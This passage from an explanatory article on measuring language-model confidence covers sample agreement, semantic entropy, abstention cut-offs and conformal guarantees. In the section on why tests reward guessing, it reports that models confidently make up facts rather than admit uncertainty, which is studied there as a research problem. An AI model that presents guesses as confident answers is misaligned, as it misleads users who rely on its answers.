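| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
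| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

The check let Qwen2.5 7B answer 46% of science questions with a limit of 10% errors, compared with 33% for the summed score and under 1% for the averaged score. On TruthfulQA, however, the summed score beat the check for all five models, and TinyLlama's check gave wrong answers higher scores than right ones. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as asking Qwen2.5 1.5B to audit the answer raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

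Phalod suggests that a model may notice a slip in its reasoning but not a false belief, since it would rely on the same belief when checking. This explanation fits the results but is unproven, because the two tests differ in other ways. The comparison leaves out the probability of each option's letter, which might have been a stronger baseline than either likelihood score.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of repeated errors. Six open models answered questions about medical images and then checked the answers in a fresh chat. On average, they accepted 71% of wrong answers. Each model's odds of accepting a mistake were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the mistake was its own, even though it wasn't told who had written the answer. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of the other models' mistakes would accept 70 to 90% of its own.

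Solving the question again wasn't a good check either. When a model had been wrong and tried again without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. Even after five rounds of checking answers and feeding the verdicts back to the model for revision, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and still accepted, depending on the dataset.

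A method called MirageCheck uses a narrower test. The model produces a rival answer and states one visible difference that would decide between the two. In a new chat, it looks for that difference without seeing either answer. It then keeps the original answer only if the evidence favours it over the rival. This cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the original answer. For the river question, a similar test would be to look up the lengths of the Tay and the Spey instead of asking again which river is longest.

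*VeriHarness* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why a model can usefully check its own answers on long tasks. Comparing several attempts shows where they disagree, so the checker can concentrate on one disputed claim. It can also look up a source or redo a calculation, and follow a checklist based on past failures. A bare P(True) prompt does none of this, so it is most likely to miss mistakes the model makes consistently.

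## Measuring agreement among sampled answers

An operator can also compare several answers without asking the model to judge any of them. The software asks the model the same question, for example, ten times and counts how often each answer appears. It returns the most common answer and uses that answer's vote share, the fraction of samples that agree with it, as the confidence score. The simplest versions need only the model's text output, so they work with any provider.

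### The majority and its vote share

Researchers first counted answers to raise accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, called their method self-consistency. The model writes $m$ chains of reasoning at a temperature above zero, and the software keeps only the final answer $a_i$ from each. The chosen answer and its vote share are

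$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a), \qquad \text{vote share} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = \hat{a})$$

Correct sampled answers tend to agree with each other more than wrong ones do, because reasoning can go wrong in many ways. Taking the most common of 40 sampled answers to each question, Google's PaLM 540B got 74.4% of GSM8K right, compared with 56.5% for a single greedy answer. Answers with a higher share of the samples were also right more often, so that share could serve as a confidence score.

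When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the token probabilities of its answer reflect only the one chain of reasoning it wrote. Vote share also avoids this problem. Each sample is a random draw from all the chains the model might write, so the share of samples that give an answer estimates the model's overall probability for that answer.

The estimate is rough when there are few samples. If an answer's true share is 0.6, the standard error with $m$ samples is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / m}$, which is 0.15 for 10 samples and 0.08 for 40.

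### Grouping answers by meaning

Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers or letters, but harder to count in free text, where the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model is asked ten times to name Scotland's longest river, and it replies "the Tay" twice, "the River Tay" twice, "it's the Tay" twice, "the Spey" three times and "the Clyde" once. If the software counts exact wordings, the Spey wins with three votes, although six replies name the Tay.

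Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, solved this by grouping the replies by meaning before measuring how widely they spread. They call the result semantic entropy. It takes three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times.
2. A smaller model, trained to recognize entailment, compares the answers in pairs. It reads each answer together with the question, because "the Tay" alone doesn't state anything. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
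3. The software works out the share $p_c$ of the samples in each group and computes the entropy.

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

The table applies the formula to the ten replies. The entropies are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Grouping | Shares | Largest share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By wording | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 (the Spey) | 1.56 |
| By meaning | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6 (the Tay) | 0.90 |

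Entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Unlike vote share, it depends on how the minority answers are spread. If six answers agree and the other four agree on a different answer, the entropy is 0.67. If those four all differ from each other, it is 1.23, yet the vote share is 0.6 in both cases. But entropy has only one value per question, so it is the same for every answer, even "the Clyde".

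If the provider returns token probabilities, the software can weight each sample by its sequence likelihood. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that counting the samples, as in the table, works about as well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True).

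They were looking for confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw would change them. In their example, a model correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib in some runs and gives a similar but wrong protein variant in others.

The entailment test makes mistakes. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its decisions by hand, 92.7% were correct for trivia questions and 95.5% for conversational questions. The test can also be too strict. When asked when a television service was launched, a model gave the exact date in some answers and only the year in others. The date implies the year but not the reverse, so the software put the answers in two groups and reported uncertainty where there was none.

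### Graphs and similarity matrices

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers belongs together, while softer variants record how similar the two answers are. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes two ways to fill a table with the similarity of every pair. One uses the probability that one answer entails the other, averaged over both directions. The other uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar lists.

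The simplest score from such a table is 1 minus the average similarity. If similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the ten river replies score 0.54.

Another variant treats the answers as points in a graph, joined by links as strong as their similarity, and estimates how many meanings there are. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, give the formula as

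$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_i)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points are connected. If the answers fall cleanly into three groups, $U$ is 3. Partial similarity gives fractions. Two answers with a similarity of $w$ count as $2/(1+w)$ meanings, which is 1 if they are identical, 2 if they are unrelated and 1.33 if $w$ is 0.5.

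Von Neumann entropy rescales the similarity table so that its diagonal sums to 1, then applies the ordinary entropy formula to the table's eigenvalues. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 have an entropy of 0.56, compared with 0 for identical answers and 0.69 for unrelated ones.

The softer scores can help a lot when the grouping is poor. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) grouped answers whose embeddings were closer than a threshold. The table shows some of the paper's AUROCs for GPT-5.4.

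| Score | Finance and law facts | Multi-step questions | Financial summaries | Reading cheques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, embedding groups | 0.507 | 0.624 | 0.492 | 0.500 |
| Von Neumann entropy, same embeddings | 0.538 | 0.668 | 0.750 | 0.774 |
| Variation in token confidence between samples | 0.721 | 0.709 | 0.560 | 0.812 |

On cheques and financial summaries, semantic entropy was useless, but von Neumann entropy gave a good signal from the same answers. This is probably because embeddings reflect the overall content of a text. Two answers that differ by one digit in an amount or a year have almost the same embedding, so the software groups them together and semantic entropy falls to zero. The similarity table still contains their small differences, which von Neumann entropy can use. With GPT-4.1 mini, however, von Neumann entropy scored only 0.468 on the summaries and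 0.581 on the cheques.

An entailment test suits such answers better. "The cheque is for £150" and "the cheque is for £750" are nearly the same sentence, but neither implies the other. None of the 13 methods that Pawar and colleagues compared uses entailment, so their results don't show how much it would have helped. Using entailment doesn't guarantee a good score either. *BEACON* (2026) groups answers by two-way entailment, and its semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.595.

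### Giving some samples more weight

In a plain vote, a flawed chain of reasoning counts as much as a sound one. Wang, Wei and colleagues tried weighting each of PaLM's chains by its length-normalized likelihood, but accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote. The likelihoods were so similar that the chains received nearly equal weights.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, looked for a signal in parts of the chain. For each token, they took the $k$ most probable candidates and averaged the negative logarithms of their probabilities:

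$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

This number is high when the model is sure, because one dominant candidate leaves very small probabilities for the rest. It is 1.97 for two candidates at 0.98 and 0.02, and 0.69 for two at 0.5. A chain's confidence can be the average over all its tokens, its least confident stretches, or its last 2,048 tokens. Each answer's score is then the total confidence of the chains that reach it, much as in a vote weighted by stated confidence.

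The software can also discard the less confident chains before the vote. The table shows accuracy on three 2025 mathematics competitions with 512 chains per question. The last column shows accuracy when the vote includes only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings.

| Model and test | One chain | Plain vote | Weighted vote, all chains | Weighted vote, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
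| GPT-OSS 120B, HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, BRUMO | 78.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |

As in 2022, weighting alone had almost no effect, changing accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in 14 pairings of a model with a test. The gains came from discarding chains, which raised accuracy in 11 pairings and lowered it in three. HMMT has only 30 problems, so GPT-OSS's four-point loss there amounts to about one problem, while DeepSeek's gain amounts to about four problems.

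Fu and colleagues acknowledge that discarding nine-tenths of the chains is risky if the model is confidently wrong. It also makes the vote share harder to interpret, because the remaining chains may agree with each other more than the full set does. An operator who wants a confidence score as well as an answer should therefore compute the share over all the chains or recalibrate the filtered share.

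Two papers from May 2026 use changes in confidence along the chain. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) gives more weight to chains whose confidence rises towards the answer and less to those whose confidence falls. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) scores each chain by how its confidence changes from start to finish, then adds up the scores for each answer. All these methods need token probabilities, so they can't be used with many commercial reasoning models.

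### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If all ten replies wrongly name the Spey, the vote share is 1 and the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant for such errors, which can come from false claims in the training data.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if a model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes.

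They then tested several scores on each kind of error separately. The probes in the table are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, and the ranges cover four models and both sets of questions.

| Score | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
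| Probe on the model itself | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes on the model and a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The first row's result was nearly guaranteed because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. These errors had to look at least as certain as the right answers, some of which varied between samples. The other rows are more informative because this selection did not force token probabilities, P(True) or the probes to fail. All of them did worse on repeated errors, although the probes still worked fairly well.

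How common the problem is depends on the questions. Pawar and colleagues found that the samples formed a single group for 39% of the wrong answers on ambiguous questions and for 99% on financial summaries. The 99% figure is probably too high, because their grouping merges answers that differ only in a name or a number. The problem is clearer on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. There, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy with entailment groups, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

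Temperature also affects how much sampled answers agree. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, which produces less variety than the 1.0 that Farquhar and colleagues used, so some of the repeated errors might have varied at a higher setting. But a higher temperature doesn't always improve detection. Pawar and colleagues tested a classifier that combined agreement with token probabilities, and its AUROC was highest at 0.5 on ambiguous questions and at 1.2 on multi-step questions.

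### Asking a second model

Different models often fail on the same questions, but they don't necessarily give the same wrong answer. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a score that needs only text. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between a model's answers and those of several other models. If a model names the Spey every time, its own samples show no disagreement. But if three of four other models always name the Tay and the fourth always names the Spey, the cross-model score is 0.75, which warns the operator.

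To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten samples from one model with two from each of five models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from different developers. The mixed samples gave a higher average AUROC on all ten datasets, by 0.15 on multi-step questions and 0.13 on translation. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still close to chance.

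A second model helps most when a question has one right answer with one usual wording. It helps less with summaries, where good answers differ, and with questions that only one model can answer correctly, because the others' disagreement makes a correct answer look uncertain. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that models trained on similar data may make the same error, in which case their agreement is misleading.

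The second model's ability also matters. Tan and colleagues added a probe on a Llama model to their probe on Qwen2.5 7B. The AUROC for repeated errors on science questions rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger Llama's probe alone reached 0.874, so much of the benefit came from using a stronger model. An operator who has such a model might do better to use it to answer the question.

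### Ambiguous questions

Samples can also disagree because the question has more than one reading. For instance, the number of jurors in a criminal trial depends on where it is held. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had PaLM write out an interpretation of the question and then answer it. They did this ten times and counted how many final answers matched the model's greedy answer, regardless of interpretation. They scored an answer as correct if it was right for any accepted reading.

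The table compares this count with sequence likelihood for PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. Coverage is the share of questions each model could answer while staying at least 80% accurate.

| Model and questions | Likelihood, AUROC | Agreement, AUROC | Likelihood, coverage | Agreement, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, clear | 0.843 | 0.830 | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| PaLM, ambiguous | 0.731 | 0.821 | 17.4% | 26.2% |
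| Flan-PaLM, clear | 0.833 | 0.797 | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| Flan-PaLM, ambiguous | 0.698 | 0.794 | 27.3% | 52.9% |

Sampling took ten times the work and gained almost nothing on clear questions, but it nearly doubled the instruction-tuned model's coverage on ambiguous ones. This may be partly because writing an interpretation makes the output longer, so its likelihood also reflects how the interpretation is worded.

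These results look more favourable than those of *Why Don't You Know?*, where every method got worse when several answers were valid, but the two studies tested different things. Stating the reading removes some of the disagreement when a question has two readings with one answer each. It doesn't help with a request to name one faction in the English Civil War, which has several right answers under a single reading.

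A low agreement score doesn't show which kind of uncertainty caused it. Cole and colleagues tried to predict from the model's outputs whether a question was ambiguous, and their best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "ambiguous". A system therefore can't use a low vote share to decide whether to ask the user for clarification or look up the answer.

### How many samples to draw

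The computation needed to generate answers grows in proportion to the number of samples, while each extra sample soon helps less. On ambiguous questions, Cole and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.769 with three samples, 0.801 with five, 0.815 with eight and 0.821 with ten. Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 samples and got the best average result with ten, though the best number varied between datasets. Checking the answers for entailment adds little computation, because the comparison model is small and compares each new answer with only one member of each group.

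Voting to raise accuracy on hard problems can take far more computation. Fu and colleagues calculate that raising Qwen3 8B from 68% to 82% on the 2025 AIME takes 511 extra chains per question and 100 million extra tokens. Their method can reduce this by stopping early. The model first generates 16 full chains, which are used to set a confidence cut-off. The method then abandons any later chain whose confidence over a stretch of 2,048 tokens falls below the cut-off, and stops sampling once one answer holds a large enough share of the weighted vote. Stopping early used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than a full vote.

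Small samples also underestimate entropy, because they miss rare meanings. McCabe and colleagues borrow a correction from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species a survey failed to find. If $f_1$ of the meanings appeared only once among $n$ samples, the estimated coverage is $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$, and the corrected entropy is

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{c} \frac{\hat{C}p_c \ln(\hat{C}p_c)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}p_c)^n}$$

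In the river example, only the Clyde appeared once, so the coverage is 0.9 and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06. McCabe and colleagues combined this idea with the count of meanings from the graph. With ten samples, their estimate was closer than the usual one to the entropy computed from 100 samples for all 20 pairs of model and dataset.

The correction can't help with repeated errors. If all ten samples agree, no meaning appears only once, so the estimated coverage is 1 and the entropy stays at zero. This may be why the correction made little difference for GPT-5.4, whose AUROC changed by at most about 0.01 on the six larger datasets that Pawar and colleagues used.

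### Predicting the outcome from one pass

A probe can avoid repeated sampling because it reads the activations from a single pass through the model, but it works less well on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on science questions and tested them on trivia, or the reverse, the AUROC for repeated errors was between 0.69 and 0.79, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 on the kind of question used for training. Farquhar and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to predict whether it would answer correctly. Its AUROC averaged 0.687, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy, and it did worse on unfamiliar questions.

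Some researchers instead train a probe to predict semantic entropy, which requires repeated sampling during training but no labelled answers. At best, the probe reproduces the result of sampling, so it can't be expected to flag an error that the model repeats every time. Catching such errors requires labelled answers, a second model or an outside source.

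## Deciding when to answer, abstain or drop a claim

Operators usually act on a confidence score by setting a cut-off, releasing the answers that score above it and withholding the rest. The right cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The break-even point

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, releasing it earns on average

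$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so releasing an answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average, and releasing one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. An operator can also work out the cut-off from the penalty. One who thinks a wrong answer cancels out nine right ones should set $t = 0.9$.

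The cut-off applies to each answer, not to the average of the answers released. Suppose 50 answers each have a 90% chance of being right and another 50 each have a 60% chance. At $t = 0.75$, the first 50 earn 30 points in total and the other 50 lose 30, so the operator should release only the first 50, even though the average chance across all 100 is 75% and meets the cut-off.

Using $t$ directly as the cut-off requires a calibrated score. If a model is overconfident by ten points, its "80%" answers are right 70% of the time, and each one loses 0.2 points on average instead of gaining 0.2. An operator with labelled answers can instead choose the cut-off that gets the most points on them, which only requires a score that generally ranks right answers above wrong ones.

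The same rule works for tasks without a single right answer, if the score comes from another source. *Self-Judge* (Ye and Ng, 2024) trained a model to rate responses to general instructions on a scale of 1 to 10, so that a system could discard any response rated below a threshold.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which amounts to setting $t$ to zero. On such a test, guessing a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring is why models still make up facts after training meant to stop them. Developers choose between models by their test scores, and a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure.

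They also explain where the made-up facts come from. A base model learns to produce text like its training data, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let it work out a missing one. They prove that a base model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at telling valid statements from false ones. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model's output statistically matches the training text. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would no longer match that text.

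A later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds experiments. Of the ten popular tests it reviews, only one gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. The article also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
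| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but if each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% compared with 20.2%. Its lower accuracy on the ordinary test therefore came from abstaining, not from having less knowledge.

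Abbott responded to this explanation with "I don't buy it" in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*. Its weakest step is from test scores to behaviour. The experiments show that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a fix, but they don't measure how often developers have rejected one for this reason. Reasoning models are usually trained with a right-or-wrong reward, which creates the same incentive more directly and would remain if developers changed only the tests.

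### Stating the stakes in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and be more cautious when they are. They tried this in February 2026 with four models. They also tested a simple check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA, where 1 is perfect. In the last four columns, each wrong answer subtracts 1 point.

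| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, with check | Penalty not stated | Not stated, with check | Penalty stated | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, which is the paper's point about incentives. Judging from the scores, it reduced GPT-5's right answers from 49% to 42% of the questions and its wrong answers from 44% to 14%. Losing 7 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 30 wrong ones is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit of a right one.

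The check alone also roughly matched or beat stating the penalty alone, and did clearly better for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still didn't abstain enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried a fuller prompt. It asks for a stated confidence, announces rewards and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The rewards are +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". If a right answer earns $\alpha$, a wrong one costs $\beta$ and abstaining earns $\gamma$, answering pays when

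$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

With these rewards, the model should answer when it is at least 70% sure. Each time the model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess to check whether it had been right to abstain. The table gives the share of PopQA questions answered and, after the slash, the share of those answers that were wrong.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
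|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% / 53.3% | 99.9% / 44.4% | 96% / 68.3% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% / 22.0% | 70% / 32.5% | 0.2% / 12.1% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% / 32.3% | 71% / 33.0% | 45% / 57.1% |
| I-CALM | 56% / 35.5% | 71% / 32.2% | 45% / 51.5% |

Simply allowing a model to say "I don't know" has unpredictable effects. Llama, for example, stopped answering almost entirely. I-CALM avoids this, mainly by having the model state its confidence. Without that instruction in the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions.

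The advantage over an ordinary cut-off is less clear. The paper reports an average improvement of 28.7% in abstention quality, which it defines as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. That average combines gains of 78% for Llama (a small model from 2024) and 16% for Gemini with a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini.

The models also don't seem to work out the break-even point. Raising the announced penalty from 1 to 100 moves that point from 70% to over 99%, so GPT-5 mini should have withheld nearly every answer. With a version of the prompt that left out the principles, it gave 90.6% of the answers it would have got right, compared with 90.0% when the penalty was 1. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a larger effect, but the model still gave 68% of those answers, even though abstaining would have scored more than any answer could.

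These results favour asking the model for a number and letting software apply the cut-off. The operator can then change the cut-off without changing the prompt, and can check the effect of each setting on labelled answers. If the decision must stay in the prompt, a reward for abstaining seems to work better than a larger penalty. Neither approach corrects the model's mistakes about its own knowledge, since Kumaran found that stated confidence and the decision to abstain share errors.

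### How often leading models guessed in late 2026

At least one well-known test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), does penalize guessing. It asks factual questions on more than 40 topics and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so answering raises a model's expected net score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it didn't get right.

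In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave these rates:

| Model | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

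The differences are too large for question difficulty to explain. They also show that a leading model doesn't have to guess.

But a low rate isn't enough to make a model useful. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that knows almost nothing can get such a rate by declining to answer almost every question.

The net score is a better guide, but only for users who consider a wrong answer as bad as a right answer is good. On the same earlier version, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right and had a net score of 43, so it must have got about 24% wrong and abstained on about 9%. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, the same answers would score about −5, slightly worse than abstaining on every question. A user with stakes that high should add a stricter cut-off rather than rely on the model's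 own decision about when to abstain.

### A threshold from 99 labelled examples

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about new answers, which testing cut-offs on labelled answers does not. Its simplest form, split conformal prediction, uses labelled examples that played no part in training the model or designing the score. Suppose an operator has 99 such examples and will accept a 10% error rate.

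1. For each question, the software samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and finds the right one. It records 1 minus the right answer's vote share, so a high number means the model gave the right answer little support.
2. It sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with $n$ examples and an error target of $\alpha$, the position is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
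3. For a new question, it returns every candidate answer whose number is no higher than the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.85, the software keeps every answer with a vote share of at least 0.15. If the model names the Tay six times, the Spey three times and the Clyde once, the software returns the Tay and the Spey. If the model names the Tay nine times and the Spey once, the software returns only the Tay.

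The guarantee comes from ranking the new question's number among the 99 from the labelled questions. If the new question is of the same kind as the labelled ones, its number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its vote shares are uncalibrated. It also holds with a poor score, but the sets become too large to be useful.

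A system that has to give one answer can abstain whenever the set contains more than one. The guarantee doesn't apply to the answers it then releases. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 60 produce a single answer and 40 produce several. The guarantee allows the sets to miss the right answer for 10 of the 100. If 8 of those misses are among the 60 single answers, 13% of the released answers are wrong, even though the guarantee holds.

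The 90% is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples and over questions. With one particular set of 99 examples, the long-run success rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, so it could easily be 87%. The answer sets might contain the right answer for 95% of geography questions but only 60% of drug-dose questions, if drug-dose questions are rare enough.

The guarantee fails if new questions differ from the labelled ones, for example because users move to a new topic or ask harder questions. It also fails if the provider replaces the model. Wrong labels undermine it too, because it then covers whether answers match the labels rather than whether they are correct.

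Open-ended questions bring another difficulty, because the right answer may not be among the samples. If this happens for 10 or more of the 99 labelled questions, the 90th smallest number is infinite, and no threshold can achieve 90%. The operator then has to draw more samples, find a better model or accept more errors, but at least learns this before anyone uses the system.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 papers on conformal methods for language models, up to early 2026, and compared the performance of 30 methods. Methods that don't need token probabilities, such as those based on agreement among samples, tended to come closer to their error targets and return smaller sets than methods that do, especially for open-ended answers. The reviewers had expected the methods based on token probabilities to do best. The comparison is only suggestive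 because the underlying tests varied in model, task and error target, but it is encouraging for operators whose providers don't return token probabilities.

### Limiting errors among released answers

Most operators care about the error rate among the answers that users see, which is the risk at a given coverage. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) aims to control this rate directly by using labelled examples to find a cut-off that, with high probability, keeps it below a chosen limit. The probability accounts for the random draw of those examples, so the guarantee applies to the particular set the operator has.

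The basic calculation uses the binomial distribution. Suppose the limit on the error rate is 10% and the operator wants to be 95% certain of meeting it. A cut-off passes if it releases 29 of the labelled answers and all are right, because a system with a 10% error rate would get 29 in a row right less than 5% of the time. If one is wrong, the operator needs 46 released answers in total.

Testing more cut-offs makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. A simple correction divides the allowed 5% chance of passing a bad cut-off by the number of cut-offs tested. With ten cut-offs, the operator needs 51 right answers in a row instead of 29. Zong and colleagues use a correction of this type to turn stated confidence into a cut-off with a guarantee.

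Lee and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a correct answer. When they required an exact match with the reference answer, the system counted many good answers as wrong and abstained far too often. They instead accept an answer if it implies the reference answer. People have to label whether it does, which is expensive, so a second version has a classifier label most of the examples. This version uses conformal prediction to limit the classifier's mistakes and accounts for them in the final guarantee.

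No method can guarantee every error rate. If a model is wrong on 30% of even its most confident answers, no cut-off will bring errors below 10%. Lee and colleagues prove that a perfectly calibrated score would be enough to reach any target. In practice, a system whose score ranks answers badly meets its error limit by answering almost nothing. As with conformal sets, the guarantee assumes that new questions are like the labelled ones.

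### Long answers, claim by claim

Abstaining makes little sense for a biography with 19 true statements and one false one. A single score for such an answer is also hard to interpret. If each of ten claims has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. To raise that chance to 90%, each claim would need to be about 99% likely to be right.

The alternative is to score each claim separately. *SelfCheckGPT*, a 2023 method by Manakul, Liusie and Gales, has the model write several more answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original with them. A sentence is probably made up if the other answers contradict it, and probably not if they support it. One version makes the comparison with the kind of entailment model used to group answers by meaning.

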